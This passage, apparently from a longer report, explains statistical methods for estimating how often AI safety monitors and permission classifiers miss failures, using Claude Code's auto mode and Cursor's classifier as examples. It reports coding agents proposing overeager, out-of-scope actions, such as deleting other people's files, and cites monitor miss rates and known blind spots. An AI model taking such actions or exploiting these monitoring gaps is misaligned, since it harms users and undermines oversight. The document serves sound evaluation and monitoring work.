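An employee's denial is a first-party label. Anthropic doesn't disclose who or what flagged the other overeager actions, who labelled the 10,000, or whether anyone reviewed them.

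The 17% miss rate matches nine misses in 52 cases (17.3%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those that nobody did.

The meaning of the published 0.4% false-positive rate depends on how Anthropic labelled the 10,000 actions. If it presumed them all harmless, 0.4% is the share of actions that the classifier blocked, or 40. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 were overeager and the classifier caught 83% of them. About 17 of the 40 blocks would then be correct, the true false-positive rate would be 0.23% rather than 0.4%, and the classifier's roughly three misses would go unrecorded. A developer who adjusted the classifier to lower the published rate further would partly be training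 it to allow overeager actions. Reviewing just the 40 blocks would correct the false-positive rate but wouldn't reveal the misses.

The two sets also can't show how common overeager actions are, because Anthropic collected them separately. The choice between the two settings in the table depends partly on that rate. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, using the first stage alone would block about 780 more harmless actions for each additional overeager one it caught. If one in 100 is overeager, it would block about 77 more.

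### Commands planted in a test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger study with correct answers known in advance. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not on which behavior. Auto mode then judged the same commands. The counts below combine Anthropic's totals with its head-to-head results.

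| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%, so labels that recorded every approval as "authorized" would have had a sensitivity of 13.6%. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may pay more attention, because the testers had no project to protect. Still, if Anthropic's employees approve overeager actions even half as readily as the testers did, building the March test set from denials alone would have missed many of those actions.

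The testers' errors and auto mode's weren't independent. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognize. Using approvals as labels would therefore have hidden nearly all of auto mode's misses.

Planting a command removes doubt about whether a case is a failure and lets researchers collect as many cases as they need. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 13% if the commands were all different. If the vendor reused a small number of commands, the interval is wider.

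A test made only of clearly dangerous commands leaves out the cases that are hard to label, such as a dangerous command the user asked for or a harmless one that goes beyond the request. The planted commands also can't show how often auto mode blocks acceptable actions or how common failures are in real use.

Other constructed tests have similar gaps. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,505 examples of model misbehavior with 1,505 acceptable responses. In the hardest category, where a model exploits loopholes in its task, they counted a response as misbehavior only if two experts agreed, and they kept only tasks that allowed a clear pair. These rules make the labels more trustworthy, but a monitor's error rates on such pairs may not hold for disputed responses.

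### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged responses

A developer can look for missed failures directly. In the previous section's example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.70 flagged 90 of 100 failures and 99 good responses, leaving 9,811 of the 10,000 responses unflagged. Without knowing how many of those are failures, the developer can:

1. Draw a random sample of the unflagged responses.
2. Mix in some flagged ones and hide the monitor's verdicts, so that reviewers don't expect every response to be good.
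3. Count the failures among the unflagged responses and calculate the highest failure rate compatible with that count.

If reviewers find no failures among n responses, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Finding none among 500 still allows a failure rate of 0.6%, or about 59 misses among the 9,811. The monitor's recall could then be as low as 90 / 149, or 60%. Finding no failures is also the most likely result here, since a sample of 500 would contain none of the ten real misses about 59% of the time. To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to check more than 1,300 responses without finding a failure.

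Even a small audit can show that a monitor isn't working. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, but human review confirmed 23 defects. A model judge had often noted such problems, but the check didn't use its notes and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing response or a broken fixed rule.

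The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they see. When two annotators independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. If reviewers recognize only 80% of failures and find none in a sample of 500, there could still be up to about 74 misses instead of 59. If the failures depend on facts that users left out, reviewers may find none however many responses they read.

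### Correcting the failure rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula

The previous section showed how label errors change the apparent failure rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, reverses that calculation:

true failure rate = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here s is label sensitivity and c is label specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model judges. A developer first estimates s and c by comparing the judge's labels with careful human labels, then enters them into the formula along with the failure rate calculated from the judge's labels on the full set.

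When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on label specificity. In the example, the labels have a sensitivity of 80% and mark 2.78% of responses as failures.

| Assumed label specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 1.00% |
| 97.5% | 0.36% |
| 97% | Below zero |

Measuring a specificity of 98% to within a quarter of a percentage point would take careful labels for about 12,000 good responses, which is more than the whole dataset.

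The formula can also correct a monitor's recall if the developer applies it separately to flagged and unflagged responses. At a threshold of 0.70, the labels mark about 74 of the 189 flagged responses and 204 of the 9,811 unflagged ones as failures. The formula corrects these counts to 90 and 10 real failures, which gives the true recall of 90%. The developer could repeat this at each threshold and choose the one that meets the target. But if they estimated label specificity at 97.9% instead of 98%, the formula would give a negative number of missed failures.

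This use of the formula assumes the labels are equally accurate for flagged and unflagged responses, which isn't true when the judge and the monitor make the same mistakes. The error rates must also be the same in the calibration set as in the data the developer wants to correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1, which means the judge hardly distinguishes failures from good responses.

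Small calibration sets can produce corrected rates below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one film catalog, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels, and estimated sensitivity at 61/70 and specificity at 91/94. It set negative corrected rates to zero and resampled both the calibration results and the main data so that its confidence intervals reflected the uncertainty in each.

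The formula can't recover information missing from the labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that it was useless for the coffee agent because the check had flagged nothing. It would be equally uninformative for auto mode if Anthropic presumed the 10,000 actions harmless. The observed block rate and the false-positive rate would then both be 0.4%, so the formula would just return the presumed failure rate of zero.

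### Combining a few careful labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of careful labels to measure how far a judge's average is off, then subtracts that error from the judge's result for the full set. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The steps are:

1. Finish adjusting the judge on separate data.
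2. Choose responses at random for careful labelling.
3. Have the judge label those responses and all the others.
4. Subtract the judge's average error on the careful sample from the failure rate it reports for the rest.

Suppose experts label 500 responses and find five failures, while the judge marks 14 of the same responses as failures. The judge's rate is too high by 9 / 500, or 1.8 percentage points. If the judge marks 2.78% of the other responses as failures, subtracting 1.8 points gives a corrected rate of 0.98%.

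Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one in large samples. But it isn't always better than ignoring the judge. With the example's error rates, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, against 0.9 from the 500 expert labels alone. The judge makes more than two mistakes for every real failure, and those mistakes add more uncertainty than its labels remove.

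A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the expert sample)

The best weight λ in the example is about 0.27, which reduces the margin of error to 0.8 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert labels such a result is worth:

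effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of expert labels, N is the total number of responses, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. In the example ρ² is about 0.22, so the 500 expert labels are equivalent to about 630. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2, a cutoff this judge only just clears.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 careful labels for each system being compared, with an absolute minimum of 15. Even 30 is far too few for rare failures. With a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 would contain no failures about three-quarters of the time.

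Choosing a threshold requires estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to both, and to cases where the labelled and unlabelled data contain different mixes of items. But the estimate of recall depends on the failures in the expert sample, and 500 random responses would contain only about five. A developer can have experts label more of the suspicious responses, as long as each response has a known chance of selection and the calculation adjusts for it.

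Error rates can also change after a developer has set the threshold. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to detect when a deployed model's average error has risen too far above its original level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. The method needs some new true labels in every round of checks.

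All of these versions treat the careful labels as correct, so any error that the experts share carries over to the corrected failure rate.

### Reporting thresholds under strict and lenient labels

Sometimes careful annotators can't settle on one label because the request supports more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting annotators select every answer they find reasonable. A developer can then create a strict set of labels, which counts a response as a failure if "failure" is a reasonable answer, and a lenient set, which does so only if "failure" is the only reasonable answer.

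Suppose annotators find 60 clear failures, 80 disputed responses and 9,860 clearly good ones. The developer wants a recall of 80%.

| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failures flagged | 48 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Disputed responses flagged | 16 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Clearly good responses flagged | 20 | 300 |
| Recall under lenient labels | 80% | 93% |
| Recall under strict labels | 46% | 80% |

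The developer should report that meeting the target requires a threshold of 0.90 under lenient labels and 0.60 under strict ones, and that the lower threshold produces about five times as many flags. The choice then depends on how serious it is to miss a disputed failure. Guerdan and colleagues similarly treat the cut-off for a label as a policy decision.

The choice of criterion can matter even more for coding agents. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and two similar products on requests that deliberately left limits unstated. In one request, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the benchmark labelled deleting another person's files as out of scope.

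The benchmark labeled 143 actions across the three products as out of scope, but 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had retrieved. A lenient standard that counted only stated rules would leave 11 failures. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed. That 54% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's labels came from denials and later flags.

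Anthropic's August announcement compares manual approval with auto mode at several severity thresholds. A model rated sessions that a safety system had flagged, scoring both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. At a severity of 7 out of 10 or higher, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other threshold tested, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. It could still be affected by errors in the model's ratings and by which sessions the safety system flagged.

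Developers can look for disputed cases by running a judge repeatedly on the same case. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar classifier for the coding tool Cursor, which was tested on 6,122 labelled examples from internal sessions and on invented dangerous cases. If the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, the team usually concluded that the policy or prompt was underspecified. Whenever the team changed which behaviors the classifier should recognize, they also had to update the test labels.

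Two sets of labels don't help with a failure that no annotator suspects, because both sets record it as good. If annotators call most responses disputed, the two thresholds may also be too far apart to guide a decision.

### Asking the user when the intent is unclear

A developer can also set two thresholds, so that the system allows actions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and asks the user about the rest. The system should ask about the specific fact it is missing. An answer to "Should I delete only the branches you created?" gives it more information than a yes or no to a command, and can guide later actions too.

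Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks also became less common. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the limits came from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct. Real users may forget a limit or state it badly, and the study didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask about limits.

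Asking users for approval too often makes their answers less reliable. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more to object to. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore usually has the agent look for a safer approach, and it prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

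The answers are first-party labels, so a developer can use them to test the monitor. But they cover only the cases that seemed unclear, so they can't replace a random sample for estimating the overall failure rate. The system also has to detect that something is missing before it can ask. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, so it would have had no reason to ask.
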